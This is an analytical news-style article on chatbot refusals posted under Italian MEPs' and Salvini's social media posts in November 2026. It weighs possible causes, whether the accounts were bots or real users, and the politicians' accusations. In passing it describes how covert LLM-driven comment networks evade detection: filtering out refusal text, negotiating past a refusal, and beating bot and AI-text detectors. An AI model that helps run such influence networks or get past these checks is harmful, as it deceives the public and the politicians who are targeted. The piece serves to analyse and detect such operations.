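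*SpecEval* is useful for comparing models from several companies, but its scores are broader, covering adherence to all kinds of written rules. A model can lose marks for refusing too readily as well as for complying when it should refuse. OpenAI's models did relatively well on rules about presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals. The Italian comments would probably score quite well on the second, since they decline without lecturing and offer some help.

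### Whether the safeguard worked

If the comments were real refusals, the safeguard worked in the narrow sense that somebody asked a model for an insult, or for a message pressuring MEPs, and did not get it. The refusal had some value, particularly if the operator had no other model ready.

The posted refusals don't show that the safeguard stopped the campaign. Suppose a network requests 1,000 comments and the model declines 50. Readers see 50 odd comments and 950 that look like ordinary people wrote them, and only the 50 make the news. If the model declines all 1,000, readers see more of the same kind of odd comment. The Italian coverage doesn't establish whether the model refused all the requests or only some, because reporters collected the refusals and no outlet published what else the same accounts had written. If those accounts' older comments under the same MEPs' posts included a run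 of fluent remarks about pledges and amendments that ended abruptly in mid-November, that would show the model had been helping for some time.

The model has to decide from the prompt. Whether a comment to an MEP is ordinary politics or deception depends on who posts it and how many copies are posted, and the prompt may not mention either. A model that declines all persuasion aimed at specific MEPs will turn away citizens with good reason to write to their representatives, while one that helps with all of it will also help any network whose operator leaves out the incriminating details. An operator can also negotiate after a refusal, as the one in Anthropic's Malaysian case did.

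The provider can detect misuse more easily than the model can, because it can see all of a customer's requests together. Several hundred nearly identical prompts about the same amendments are suspicious even if each one is harmless. Providers now rely heavily on this kind of monitoring. According to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed. It still reviewed its customers' applications then, but in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register them and switched to a mixture of automated and manual monitoring.

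In April 2025, OpenAI went further and stopped assessing new models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people (Fortune, 2025). It said it would address that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used the models. This is reasonable if the monitoring is good, because the scale of an operation is easier to see in use than in a laboratory. But in Italy the first public sign of trouble was the comments themselves, and no provider had announced that it had found the operator.

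The refusals exposed the supposed network, which successful comments might never have done. But this was a side effect that depended on the operator's carelessness. If a script had discarded every answer containing "I cannot", neither the refusals nor the refused insults would have appeared on Salvini's page, but the script would still have posted every comment the model agreed to write.

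## What could have set off the refusals in mid-November

If the Italian comments came from a script that posted every answer unread, something probably changed shortly before they appeared. Many newspapers pointed to outages at Microsoft and OpenAI. Alessandro Orlowski, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Sky TG24, thought the operators had lost an old, permissive model. The operator may also have changed something, such as the prompt. That possibility got much less attention, though it fits the reports at least as well. (Somebody who staged the comments would have needed no trigger at all.)

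### The outages

The Microsoft failure lasted almost a full day, from 17:20 Italian time on Thursday 12 November to 17:10 on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's final report. Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on Saturday, a few hours before the first newspaper stories about the comments.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers of Exchange Online, its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Under that load the servers stopped responding. The report lists 14 affected services, including Teams, SharePoint and the AI assistant Copilot. Azure, the cloud platform through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, is not on the list.

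The idea that ChatGPT had also failed seems to come from coverage of the outage on 13 November. Sky TG24's *Outlook e Microsoft down, cosa sappiamo e quali sono le conseguenze* (2026) described knock-on effects at other technology companies that use Microsoft's infrastructure. Zazoom's *Microsoft down* (2026) reproduces a headline from the news site Today that mentioned problems "for ChatGPT too", but the text below the headline described blocked access to email and calendars.

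The notices from OpenAI and Anthropic, both titled *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026), are just as narrow. A connector lets a chatbot read a customer's data in another service. OpenAI listed only "Connectors/Apps" as affected. Anthropic warned that requests to mail, SharePoint, Teams chat and calendars might fail, and listed only Claude.ai as affected. Neither notice mentions a fault in the models or the API.

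OpenAI had API trouble that week. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) reported problems with 14 components. On 11 November, logins and several ChatGPT features failed, and more API requests than usual returned errors, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026). That night, customers also could not start new runs of Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT tool for automated work. APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026) reports that this incident lasted 9 hours and 42 minutes.

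OpenAI had four incidents in four days, so the timing is only weak evidence that an outage set off the refusals. Strange comments that began on almost any day that week would have followed some outage.

An outage also seems unlikely to have produced these comments. A failed request normally produces an error, so a careless script would post nothing, or perhaps the error text. A polite refusal means the model was working. The comments seem to have outlasted the Microsoft failure, since il Giornale was still describing them in the present tense at noon on 15 November.

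An outage could still have caused refusals indirectly. Some developers' software sends a request to a second model when the first fails. If the backup was stricter, it would have refused prompts that the usual model accepted. This is probably the best version of the outage theory, but it fits OpenAI's API errors better than Microsoft's email failure. If it were true, the refusals would also have come in bursts that ended when the main model came back, and nobody has reported that pattern.

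Orlowski considered the Microsoft link weak, but allowed for an exception if the operators had used Microsoft 365 to organise their prompts. If they kept the prompts in a spreadsheet that the script could no longer open, the model would have received an incomplete prompt and would most likely have asked for the missing text. But the refusals mention MEPs, amendments and a pledge, so most of the request must have arrived. This explanation is still possible, but only if the missing part happened to be something that had made the request look acceptable, such as a description of the organisation behind the campaign.

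According to Sky TG24, some people suspected the connectors instead. But a chatbot that can't open a mailbox usually says so, and a connector failure wouldn't explain why the refusals mentioned insults to a political party.

### A retired or replaced model

Orlowski's explanation was that OpenAI and Anthropic often replace older models with newer ones, which have stronger safeguards and refuse requests that the old ones fulfilled. He called the comments the typical result of an upgrade to an API service. His quoted reference to an old type of "API key" confuses the key with the model, though his explanation doesn't depend on this detail. A key identifies the customer, while the software specifies the model separately in each request.

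Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* offers some support for the idea that a switch to a newer, stricter model set off the refusals, since the company describes retiring older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. But newer models are not always stricter. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to reduce refusals of requests that a model should accept. Anthropic has relaxed its rules on lobbying since 2025, so a recent Claude model might be more likely than an old one to help with a comment on farm markets.

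The main difficulty is that retiring a model usually breaks the software that depends on it. Developers can request a fixed version, whose name often includes a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514. After the shutdown date, a request for that version returns an error instead of an answer, as Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* explains for OpenAI's models. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in June, the automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automated task using them would fail. A bot network tied to a retired version would therefore have stopped commenting.

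Orlowski's account better fits a *model alias*, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. An August entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* lists two such names, both ending in "-latest", for models used in computer security. Software that requests an alias can start receiving answers from a different model without an error or a change to its own code. But not every short name moves to a new model. According to PulseAugur's *Anthropic retires Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet models on June 15*, claude-sonnet-4-0 pointed only to the dated version above and stopped working along with it.

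Azure comes closer to what Orlowski described, because it can upgrade customers to a newer model automatically. It also sets its own retirement dates. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists 1 October 2026 for some uses of GPT-4o and 14 October for the GPT-4.1 models, and the later date is still about a month before the comments. Automatic upgrades for standard GPT-4o customers began three weeks before their retirement date in March, so a delay until mid-November would be surprising.

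The other notices for the autumn show no obvious cause either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 30 November as the date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two weeks too late. The next shutdown on OpenAI's list was an image model on 1 December, with versions of GPT-5 to follow later that month. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company released a security model, two image models and a telephone feature between 2 and 5 November, but none of these is a natural replacement for a model that writes comments.

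This doesn't rule out a change of model, because a provider can move an alias without retiring anything. A 14 November thread on OpenAI's developer forum is titled "Model automatic change with no conf change", which suggests that a developer thought their model had switched by itself. The thread had only three replies, and there would probably have been many more complaints if OpenAI had moved a popular alias that week.

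Such a switch would also have affected every customer using the alias, so other careless bot networks, on other subjects and in other countries, should have started posting refusals at about the same time. The only reported targets are Italian politicians, nearly all from one committee. Similar comments elsewhere may have gone unnoticed, and most operators may filter their output, but the narrow range of targets still makes a cause at the provider less likely.

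### A change made by the operator

An operator can cause refusals by changing the prompt, without any fault or upgrade at the provider. For example, if somebody changed the script's request from "a short comment on the CMO proposal" to "a short comment persuading these MEPs to sign our pledge", the same model might write the first comment but refuse to write the second. The operator could have seen the change as a small improvement.

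The operator may also have started a new campaign. This would explain why the comments were concentrated under posts by members of the Agriculture Committee, and why the refusals mentioned specifics such as a pledge and amendments. Fidanza described earlier campaigns, so another one starting in November would not be unusual.

In that case the refusals could have begun with the first comment, and the operator must not have looked at any of the results. That is careless, and people tend to test new software before they leave it to run unattended. But the other triggers also require an operator who left refusals online for days.

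The operator may also have switched tools. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November as the closing date for Agent Builder, a product for building automated systems. OpenAI advised customers to move to other tools, including Workspace Agents. An operator who switched could have ended up with a stricter model or lost instructions from the old set-up.

The deadline for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same day. Anthropic had warned its customers on 30 September, and a sensible customer would have changed models before the old one stopped working. A retirement can therefore lead to refusals before its official date. Much of Orlowski's explanation remains possible, although the operator would have made the change, and there is no evidence that this operator used either product.

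Here too, a campaign about farm markets doesn't readily explain the comments on Salvini's post or the refusal to insult a party. If two unrelated operators produced the two kinds of refusal, it would be odd for both to have made a bad change in the same week, so a common cause, such as a model alias that switched to a stricter model, would become more likely. If one operator was behind both, a bad prompt or a new tool is enough to explain the refusals.

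Perhaps nothing changed in mid-November. Refusals are partly random, so a network could have been leaving occasional ones under politicians' posts for months before one reached Salvini's much larger audience. But Giordano saw essentially the same message every time one of the six MEPs posted, which seems too regular for random refusals.

### Which trigger fits best

| Trigger | Expected output | Timing | Accounts that fail at once | Fit with the reports |
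|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Errors or silence; refusals only by an indirect route | During the outage | Every account using the failed service, whoever runs it | Poor: the dates roughly match, but the text does not |
| Model change at the provider | Refusals of prompts that used to work; errors if the software names a retired version | From the switch until the operator reacts | Every account using that model, whoever runs it | Fair: the text matches, but no known switch does, and the targets are few |
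| New prompt, campaign or tool | Refusals as soon as the operator makes the change | Whenever the operator chooses | Only the accounts in that campaign | Good for the six MEPs, weaker for Salvini |

A change by the operator is the best supported of the three explanations, though only slightly better supported than a model change. This is mainly because it accounts for the narrow choice of targets and doesn't require an event that somebody else should have noticed. But an operator can make a change on any date without leaving a public trace, so the lack of evidence against this explanation is only weak support for it.

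The log of requests sent to the model, with the time, full prompt, answering model and answer for each, would show what set off the refusals. If the answering model changed but the prompt didn't, Orlowski was right, at least broadly. If only the prompt changed, the operator caused the refusals. An outage would show up as a run of errors, followed by answers from a backup model or by prompts with a piece missing.

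The accounts' older comments could partly answer the question without the log. If they never mentioned farm markets before the refusals, a new campaign would be the natural explanation. If they did, a new campaign would be unlikely, but the comments still wouldn't show whether the prompt or the model had changed.

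## Fake accounts, real users or imitators

On 15 November, after almost a day of national coverage, Fanpage reported that many of the accounts posting the refusals belonged to real users. If so, the common explanation that a network of fake accounts malfunctioned is incomplete or wrong.

Zazoom's summary of Fanpage's article says in one sentence that "many" of the accounts are real users, and in another that the bots are connected to real people's profiles "in some cases". These claims don't quite match, since "many" could mean most of the accounts and "some cases" only a handful. The summary doesn't say how many accounts Fanpage checked or how it decided that a user was real. Giordano, writing in il Giornale the same day, also thought that the campaign probably used both genuine and fake profiles, but he gave no numbers either.

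The summary of Fanpage's findings calls the comments a coordinated campaign. The accounts could still be real, because an account can belong to a real person, with friends and holiday photos, and publish comments that software wrote.

### How a refusal could reach a real person's account

An operator may have taken the account over. *#ElectionWatch* (2018), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that bots usually use hijacked or newly created accounts. A hijacked profile would probably show a sudden break, such as years of Italian posts about family and football followed by English comments on European farm law. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) covers this general kind of change. An owner who came forward to deny writing the comment would be better evidence of a takeover.

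The owner may also have given software permission to post. An Italian precedent involves Salvini's own party. When Salvini appeared on the television channel LA7 on 23 January 2018, the blogger and fact-checker David Puente noticed many Twitter accounts promoting the appearance in the same words at the same time. DFRLab found that 154 accounts had posted the identical text within 74 seconds.

Some of the account owners appeared to be genuine, although timing like that usually suggests fake accounts. Puente traced the posts of two accounts to a program called LegaNordIllustrator, which had links to the party's official Twitter account. One owner mixed the Salvini posts with Xbox adverts, a few remarks of his own and a selfie that matched his profile picture. Another had written nothing personal since August 2017, but the automatic posts continued.

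These people had apparently signed up for this. Before the 2014 European elections, the Lega had invited supporters to register their Facebook or Twitter profiles and become a "spokesperson" for Salvini, after which the profiles would like and share his posts automatically. DFRLab called the accounts "selfbots". The program seemed to work through a fixed list, because the same users posted in almost the same order each time. Some of them were also among the 156 accounts that shared one picture urging a no vote within about five minutes on the night before the December 2016 referendum.

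Fanpage worked with DFRLab to cover the 2018 election, so its newsroom had good reason to know that an Italian bot account can belong to a real person.

An organisation with a view on the CMO proposal could build a similar tool around a language model. Supporters would sign up, the model would write a slightly different comment for each, and any refusal would appear under a supporter's name. This is an inference, and nobody has identified such a tool, but one would explain the real profiles, the pledge, the amendments and the comments that followed each new post by the six MEPs. It would explain the English text less well, unless the campaign ran in several countries, and it would not explain the comments under Salvini's memorial post. The 2018 case is a precedent only for the technique and does not connect the Lega with the comments of 2026.

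A simpler tool might write the comment and leave the supporter to paste it. People sometimes paste a chatbot's answer without editing it. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use language models when dealing with disinformation, one participant posted an answer, openly labelled as coming from an AI, that still included the words "Sure, I will help with that". One distracted supporter could easily paste a refusal under a politician's post, but it is hard to believe that dozens did so in the same few days.

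Finally, people may have copied the phrase as a joke. Once it was in the headlines, anybody could post it under Salvini's next photo, which would produce identical comments from real accounts. This is also an inference, but a fairly safe one given how people behave in comment sections.

The first comments can't have been jokes about the news, because they appeared before any coverage. On the afternoon of 14 November, a few hours after the story broke, Il Fatto Quotidiano described two days of such comments. Some users may have copied a strange comment they saw under a post before any newspaper wrote about it, but someone or something still had to post the original. Fanpage's article came a day later and concerned comments from "the last few hours", so the accounts it looked at may have included far more people joking than a sample from 13 November would have.

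### The fox8 network

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, measured how often accounts that post a chatbot's stock phrases belong to people. They searched Twitter, now X, for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT then used in many of its refusals, and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023.

In a manual check of 100 of the accounts, 76 were judged to be probably people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers, and the rest were judged to be probably bots. With a sample of that size, the share of people among all the accounts could be from about two thirds to five sixths.

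By that standard, it would be no surprise if some of the Italian accounts belonged to real users, but the figure doesn't apply well here. ChatGPT was a novelty in early 2023, and people shared its answers because they found them funny or interesting. Far fewer people would have a reason to post a refusal about agricultural markets under an MEP's photo, at least before the story broke.

Yang and Menczer found their network through a different clue, the links that some of the bot-like accounts kept posting to the same three websites. One of the sites, fox8.news, gave the network its name. All three were registered within two days in February 2023, and they pressed visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers then identified every account that linked to any of the sites, 1,140 in total. Most of these accounts promoted cryptocurrency.

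The accounts also followed one another far more evenly than ordinary users do. Any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group that had posted the same AI phrase. The researchers started from the refusals, but the links and the connections between accounts showed that they belonged together. The Italian comments quoted in newspapers contain no links, so an investigator would have to rely on the connections, the timing and the accounts' other activity.

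The study also gives a reason to be careful with Fanpage's claim. Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, and they posted a believable mix of tweets, replies and retweets, along with selfies stolen from other people. Yang and Menczer thought even experts would struggle to identify one by looking at it in isolation. A reporter who opened the profiles under Salvini's post one by one could easily have mistaken accounts like these for real users.

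Among the network's recent tweets, the researchers found 1,205 that revealed the use of a language model. About 81% came from requests for harmful or negative content, 12% from requests the model could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter, and 4% from other forbidden requests, such as those for financial advice or political opinions. The researchers warned against concluding that the bots mostly posted abuse, because harmless requests seldom produce refusals and so are rarely detected this way. Likewise, refusals to insult an Italian party don't show that a network mostly posted insults.

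The researchers studied one network on one platform, and its operator was careless. They expected other operators to filter out the telltale phrases. They also could not be sure that ChatGPT had written everything the accounts posted, and Twitter made the work difficult to repeat by ending free access for researchers.

### Detecting accounts that don't give themselves away

Yang and Menczer also tested whether software could have found the fox8 accounts without the telltale tweets. Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts using more than 1,000 features, missed almost all of them. GPTZero, which is meant to recognise AI-written text, rated even the refusals as human-written.

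A text classifier from OpenAI did better, at least on a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, where its F1 score was 0.84. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bots detected with the share of flagged accounts that really are bots. The researchers then ran the classifier on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it flagged 815. They examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some had scored highly because they had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored even "thank you" and "amen" above its threshold for machine-written text. Comments under politicians' posts are often about that short.

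Those tools are now out of date, but more recent work describes similar problems. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) traces modern research on the subject to a study of a 2014 Italian mayoral election. Detectors built for older spam accounts did much worse on accounts designed to look human. *TeleTwin* (2026), which presents a simulation of Telegram for testing detection methods, reports that detectors trained on traditional data also lost accuracy on a simulated network of accounts driven by language models.

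Researchers have moved from judging accounts one at a time to looking for groups of accounts that share the same material or act at nearly the same moment. This approach also suits operations that mix software with real people, as *TeleTwin* says the more sophisticated ones do. Language models make it easy to avoid posting matching text, so timing and behaviour become more important. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines evidence from the text with patterns of behaviour.

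*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), from Indiana University, describes detectors trained on Reddit and Telegram data. It says that the detectors can mistake real people for bots, and that a person should review any case before a platform punishes the account. If Fanpage is right, automatic bans in Italy could affect people who had lost control of their accounts or were only joking.

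Searching for stock phrases takes less work, but the searcher has to choose the right ones. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used a list of refusal phrases that researchers compiled by reading models' answers. The English list for GPT-4.1 includes "I'm sorry, but", "I can't comply with" and "I cannot fulfill". Going by the Italian translations, neither kind of comment would match anything on the list. Many of its phrases refer to repeating or reproducing text, presumably because the researchers had asked the models to do that. Searching for the fox8 phrase would have missed the Italian comments too. A better way to find more of them would be to search for their own unusual wording, such as "specific MEPs" together with "pledge".

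### One refusal or many at once

Suppose that a network of fake accounts publishes every answer it receives, and that 1% of its comments are refusals. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that one refusal makes another no more likely. The chance that an account gets through *n* comments without a refusal is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that it exposes itself at least once is

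1 − 0.99^n

For an account with 50 comments this is about 39%, and for one with 200 it is about 87%.

The 1% is an assumption, but the fox8 figures are close to it. Those accounts had posted about 150 tweets each on average, so 1,205 self-revealing tweets would be around 0.7% of the total, or slightly over 1% excluding retweets. This probably overstates the rate for networks in general, since Yang and Menczer found the accounts through their self-revealing tweets.

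At a steady refusal rate of 1%, a network of 100 accounts with 50 comments each would eventually have about 40 exposed accounts, but the refusals would be scattered over its whole history and under many different posts. The Clemson researchers saw roughly this pattern on X in 2024.

If 100 accounts each leave one comment under a post, and each comment independently has a 1% chance of being a refusal, the expected number of refusals is one and the chance of ten or more is about one in 13 million. If ten did appear together, it would be sensible to conclude that the errors weren't independent.

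The comments might have had a shared cause. A stricter model or a badly worded prompt could raise the refusal rate from 1% to nearly 100% for every account at once. Alternatively, software could have distributed a single text to many accounts, or people could have copied a comment they saw. The reports of long runs of identical comments under Salvini's post, and of similar ones whenever the six MEPs posted, fit a shared cause or copying much better than unrelated accidents.

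Judging this argument requires the total number of comments as well as the number of refusals. Reporters were looking for refusals, so in a large enough network they would have found plenty even if nothing unusual had happened. At a refusal rate of 1%, 10,000 comments over several months would include about a hundred refusals, but a hundred in one afternoon, from accounts that normally post a few comments a day, would be too many for that rate.

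Comparing the texts would help to distinguish a shared cause from copying, since copies tend to match down to the punctuation.

### A protest or a staged revolt

Il Giornale published two explanations that don't require any malfunction. Giordano's explanation was that users were reposting the refusals to protest against AI systems that decline political questions. He assumed that they would have automated even the reposting.

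A campaigner might, for instance, have asked a chatbot for help in persuading MEPs, received a refusal and posted it under their photos in annoyance. That would explain the CMO wording and the real profiles. But protesters generally want others to notice what they are protesting about, and the quoted comments contain no complaint, slogan or mention of an AI company. Members of the Agriculture Committee are also an odd audience for a grievance about chatbots. Giordano suggested a protest only as an alternative to a pressure campaign.

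Francesca Galici had suggested the evening before, also in il Giornale, that somebody had set up the bots to post exactly these messages, so that they would seem to rebel against whoever had hired them. She cited as support the number of people who were outraged at the wrong target that day. But a real malfunction would have caused the same outcry, so the reaction is hardly evidence of a plan.

Anyone staging a revolt would presumably want to incriminate somebody, but the Italian refusals name no client and no party. The CMO comment is so technical that it seems to have sat under the MEPs' posts for days before the press took an interest. The comment about insulting a party would make a better hoax because anybody can understand it. It also offers a neutral account of some proposal, which would be a strange detail to invent, but a hoaxer could have got it by asking a chatbot for the insult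 and copying its answer.

In a well-documented hoax of this type, an X account called "hisvault.eth" posted what looked like a computer error message on 18 June 2024, as the internet news site Daily Dot reported at the time. According to the message, the account's ChatGPT credits had run out. The message also gave the account's origin as "RU" and included an instruction in Russian to argue in support of the Trump administration on Twitter, in English. When another user joked that the Russian security service had forgotten to pay its AI bill, the account replied with a joke.

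Doubts appeared within hours. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) preserves a note from X's fact-checking programme pointing out that errors from the real API have a different format. A participant had rated the note helpful by 13:37 UTC that day.

OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) confirmed that the message could not have come from the company's models. Somebody appeared to have written it by hand. It imitated JSON, a standard format for exchanging data between programs, but broke the format's rules and got the model's name wrong. The activity probably originated in the United States.

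But the account had used OpenAI's models for its earlier posts. Its operator had mainly told the model to be argumentative, and the account had quarrelled with strangers about motorcycles, fantasy games and whether the Earth is flat. An investigator who looked only at the account's history would have found real signs of automation and might have accepted the error message as genuine too. An investigator could also make the reverse mistake of assuming that an account is run by hand because its error message is fake.

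The original post received five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, while posts about it spread at least a thousand times further. OpenAI thought this was partly because many people believe Russian trolls can be laughably inept. A bot that publicly refuses its instructions has a similar appeal, so the Italian story would have appealed to journalists even before they checked it.

The check that exposed the 2024 hoax looked for data-format errors in a fake error message, so it is less useful in Italy, where the refusals are in ordinary prose. A clumsy imitation might contain phrasing that no current model would use. But a genuine refusal that somebody copied would pass any test of wording, and only the AI company's or Meta's records could show where it came from.

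### Telling the explanations apart

The two precedents suggest checking when each account first posted a refusal, what it had posted before, and the exact wording of the comment. No single check is enough to tell fake accounts, real users and imitators apart, but each explanation predicts a different combination of results.

| Explanation | First refusal | Account history | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
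| Network of fake accounts | Before the news, soon after the politician's post | Batches of similar accounts, perhaps with earlier comments on the same proposal | Small variations, or one shared text |
| Hijacked profiles | Before the news | A sudden change of language, subject or activity | As for fake accounts |
| Supporters using a campaign tool | Before the news, perhaps in a repeated order | Personal posts mixed with automated ones for one cause | Small variations, or one shared text |
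| Jokes | After the first comments became visible, mostly after the news | Ordinary, with no interest in EU farm markets | Exact copies, some of them in Italian |
| Protest | At any time | Complaints about AI refusals elsewhere | Copies of a refusal, probably with some explanation |
| Staged revolt | Before the news | No earlier comments in which the supposed campaign worked | Possibly one text, or details that don't fit a real model |

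The order in which the accounts posted deserves more attention than it got. In the Lega's case, a list of names and times was enough to show that one program controlled the accounts, even though many had real owners. Somebody could make a similar list from the comments under two or three of Fidanza's or Nardella's posts. If the same accounts appeared in the same order each time, jokers would be an unlikely explanation. A random order would be less informative, because an operator can easily shuffle the accounts.

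A comment's language is a quick test for whether it is a joke. Most Italian readers read the English comments in translation, and newspapers translated them differently. An Italian comment that matched Corriere della Sera's translation word for word would almost certainly come from someone who had read the paper. An English comment could come from the original source or from someone who had copied it from the comment section.

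Different comments may have different explanations. A campaign might have produced the refusals under the MEPs' posts, and people might then have copied the funnier one under Salvini's. In that case, there would be both real users, as Fanpage reported, and bots, as the other newspapers did, in proportions that nobody has measured. An investigator should therefore separate the comments posted before la Repubblica's article appeared, early in the afternoon of 14 November, from those posted afterwards. If most of the real users commented only after the article, Fanpage's finding would be weak evidence about who started it. If they were already commenting on 12 or 13 November, hijacked profiles and a campaign tool would become much more likely.

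## Who was accused of running the campaign

Politicians began accusing people on the afternoon of 14 November, within hours of the first reports. Members of the Lega blamed politically motivated Italians. Carlo Fidanza suggested that environmental and animal-rights campaigners were responsible, and complained that people on the left were blaming the right. None of their quoted statements included an account name, a payment record or anything else that would identify an operator. The politicians relied on the text of the comments, the list of recipients, and their own experience of political opponents.

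### The Lega's accusation

Claudio Borghi, a Lega senator, made his accusation early. In its 17:06 article, Sky TG24 quoted him as saying that the Lega annoyed somebody who had now been caught red-handed. He said the malfunction had shown that the culprits were very Italian hackers, not Russian ones. Ten minutes later, Secolo d'Italia's *Commenti social contro Fidanza, Salvini e altri politici* (2026) stated much the same as fact. Both used the unusual word *italianissimi* ("very Italian"), so the article was probably repeating Borghi's accusation, not confirming it independently.

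Salvini spoke to reporters the same day at a stand of the Lega's youth wing in Rome. Zazoom's *Social Salvini* (2026) reproduces his answer from LaPresse. He said he was not accusing anyone, because he wanted the police to find out who was behind "hundreds" of fake profiles. But he said these profiles insulted the Lega on its own pages and praised the left on the left's pages, and he feared "politically aligned" Italians were behind them. He hoped nobody would bring up Russian hackers, saying people now blamed them for rain and stolen bicycles.

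The Lega's official complaint was more cautious. According to the headline in Zazoom's *Commenti identici sotto i post di Salvini Fidanza e Nardella La Lega* (2026), the party said "armies of bots" were polluting public debate and it wanted to know who ran them.

The remarks about Russia answered a theory that few people seem to have proposed. Russian disinformation had been in the news, and in October it came before Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services. But Postilla's *Bot sotto i post di Salvini* (2026) mentions no outlet that blamed Russia for these comments in its overview of the coverage.

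The malfunction doesn't support Borghi's conclusion. The refusals were in English and contained nothing about the operator's nationality. They also didn't name the party the operator wanted to insult. It could have been either the Lega or the Partito Democratico, since a politician's supporters, real or fake, often abuse the other side in the comments under his posts.

Secolo d'Italia described the bots as a weapon against the Lega and the right. Almost an hour and a half earlier, Il Fatto Quotidiano had named Dario Nardella and Camilla Laureti, both of the Partito Democratico, among the politicians affected. An operator who only wanted to hurt the right would have had little reason to comment under their posts.

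Salvini's claim is easier to check because, if it is true, older comments from the same profiles should insult the Lega and praise the left. But he gave no examples, and Zazoom's *Salvini denuncia centinaia di profili falsi sui social* (2026), a summary of an article about his claim, notes that the article gives no exact number of profiles, names no platforms and offers no evidence that the profiles were fake or coordinated.

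The lack of refusals to praise the left isn't evidence against him, because a model would usually agree to write a compliment. But the refusals would look the same if nobody had praised the left.

### Fidanza's accusation and the one he was answering

In the video that il Giornale quoted, Fidanza complained that somebody was trying to influence his vote. He said that such campaigns, when they target MEPs who work on agriculture, "almost always" come from the "ultra-environmentalist and ultra-animal-rights" world. He named no organisation and was describing earlier campaigns, but he clearly implied that this one had the same origin.

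His suspicion deserves some weight because an MEP on the Agriculture Committee knows a good deal about who lobbies its members, and because his account, unlike Salvini's, explains why Partito Democratico MEPs received the same comments. But the campaigns he remembers may not be typical. A group that organises thousands of emails generally wants MEPs to know what it stands for, while a company or trade association may prefer to ask for a meeting. A campaign that uses fake accounts hides its sponsor, so even an MEP who had been targeted by many such campaigns could be wrong about who ran them.

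Fidanza's party, Fratelli d'Italia, and the Greens already opposed each other on farm policy. Magenta (2026), in *L'accordo del Consiglio su PAC divide eurodeputati italiani*, reported on 27 October that Fratelli d'Italia had called a deal between EU farm ministers an "Italian victory", while the Greens had called it a weak proposal. The deal concerned the common agricultural policy (CAP), the EU's system of farm support, not the CMO proposal. The dispute may help explain why Fidanza thought of environmentalists first, but it is not evidence against them.

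Fidanza also said that some left-wing politicians and newspapers were insinuating that his own side, the right, had given the bots their orders, and that anyone who turned victims into culprits should be ashamed. He named none of these politicians or newspapers in the remarks Il Giornale quoted.

The left-leaning press seems to have been milder than he suggested. Postilla didn't describe any of the left-leaning outlets in its comparison as blaming the right. Its descriptions are very short, though, so they could have left out an insinuation further down in an article, and they don't cover what politicians said on social media.

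Press coverage shows some signs of the suspicion that Fidanza was complaining about. The news site Virgilio wrote on 15 November that people had already suggested that politicians were using such systems themselves, according to the extract in Zazoom's *Rivolta dei bot sugli account social dei politici italiani Non posso scriverlo* (2026). Another headline, which Zazoom lists without naming the outlet, describes an AI failure that "overwhelms the Lega", which could mean either that the Lega was the victim of the bots or that it was running them.

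Il Giornale's Francesca Galici dismissed the idea that the politicians had paid for the comments, citing the kind of comments they got. This is a poor argument, because a malfunction can embarrass whoever is paying. A better reason to doubt the idea is that Fidanza had no need to buy comments meant to persuade him. Also, a politician who buys comments to look popular would normally ask for friendly ones, which a model would be unlikely to refuse to write.

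The theory is a little more plausible for Salvini's page. Somebody who wanted to liven up the discussion there might have ordered insults against his opponents, and a refusal of that request would have looked like the one that appeared. The Lega had also previously automated its supporters' accounts, with their permission. But that is no evidence that it ordered these comments, and the theory doesn't explain the refusals about the CMO proposal.

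The Partito Democratico MEPs could help test Fidanza's account, since they received similar comments and don't share his politics. Il Giornale quotes none of them in its two articles.

### What the CMO proposal would change

The case against environmental and animal-rights groups depends partly on what the CMO proposal contains. Giordano wrote in il Giornale that the Agriculture Committee still had to settle its position on a "new" CMO proposal, but he didn't say which one he meant.

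It was probably not the CMO reform described in Targatocn.it's *Agricoltura, Bergesio (Lega)* (June 2026). In that article, the Lega senator Giorgio Maria Bergesio welcomed the reform's approval in Brussels and presented it as a stop to synthetic meat and to "meat sounding", which means selling meat-free products under names associated with meat.

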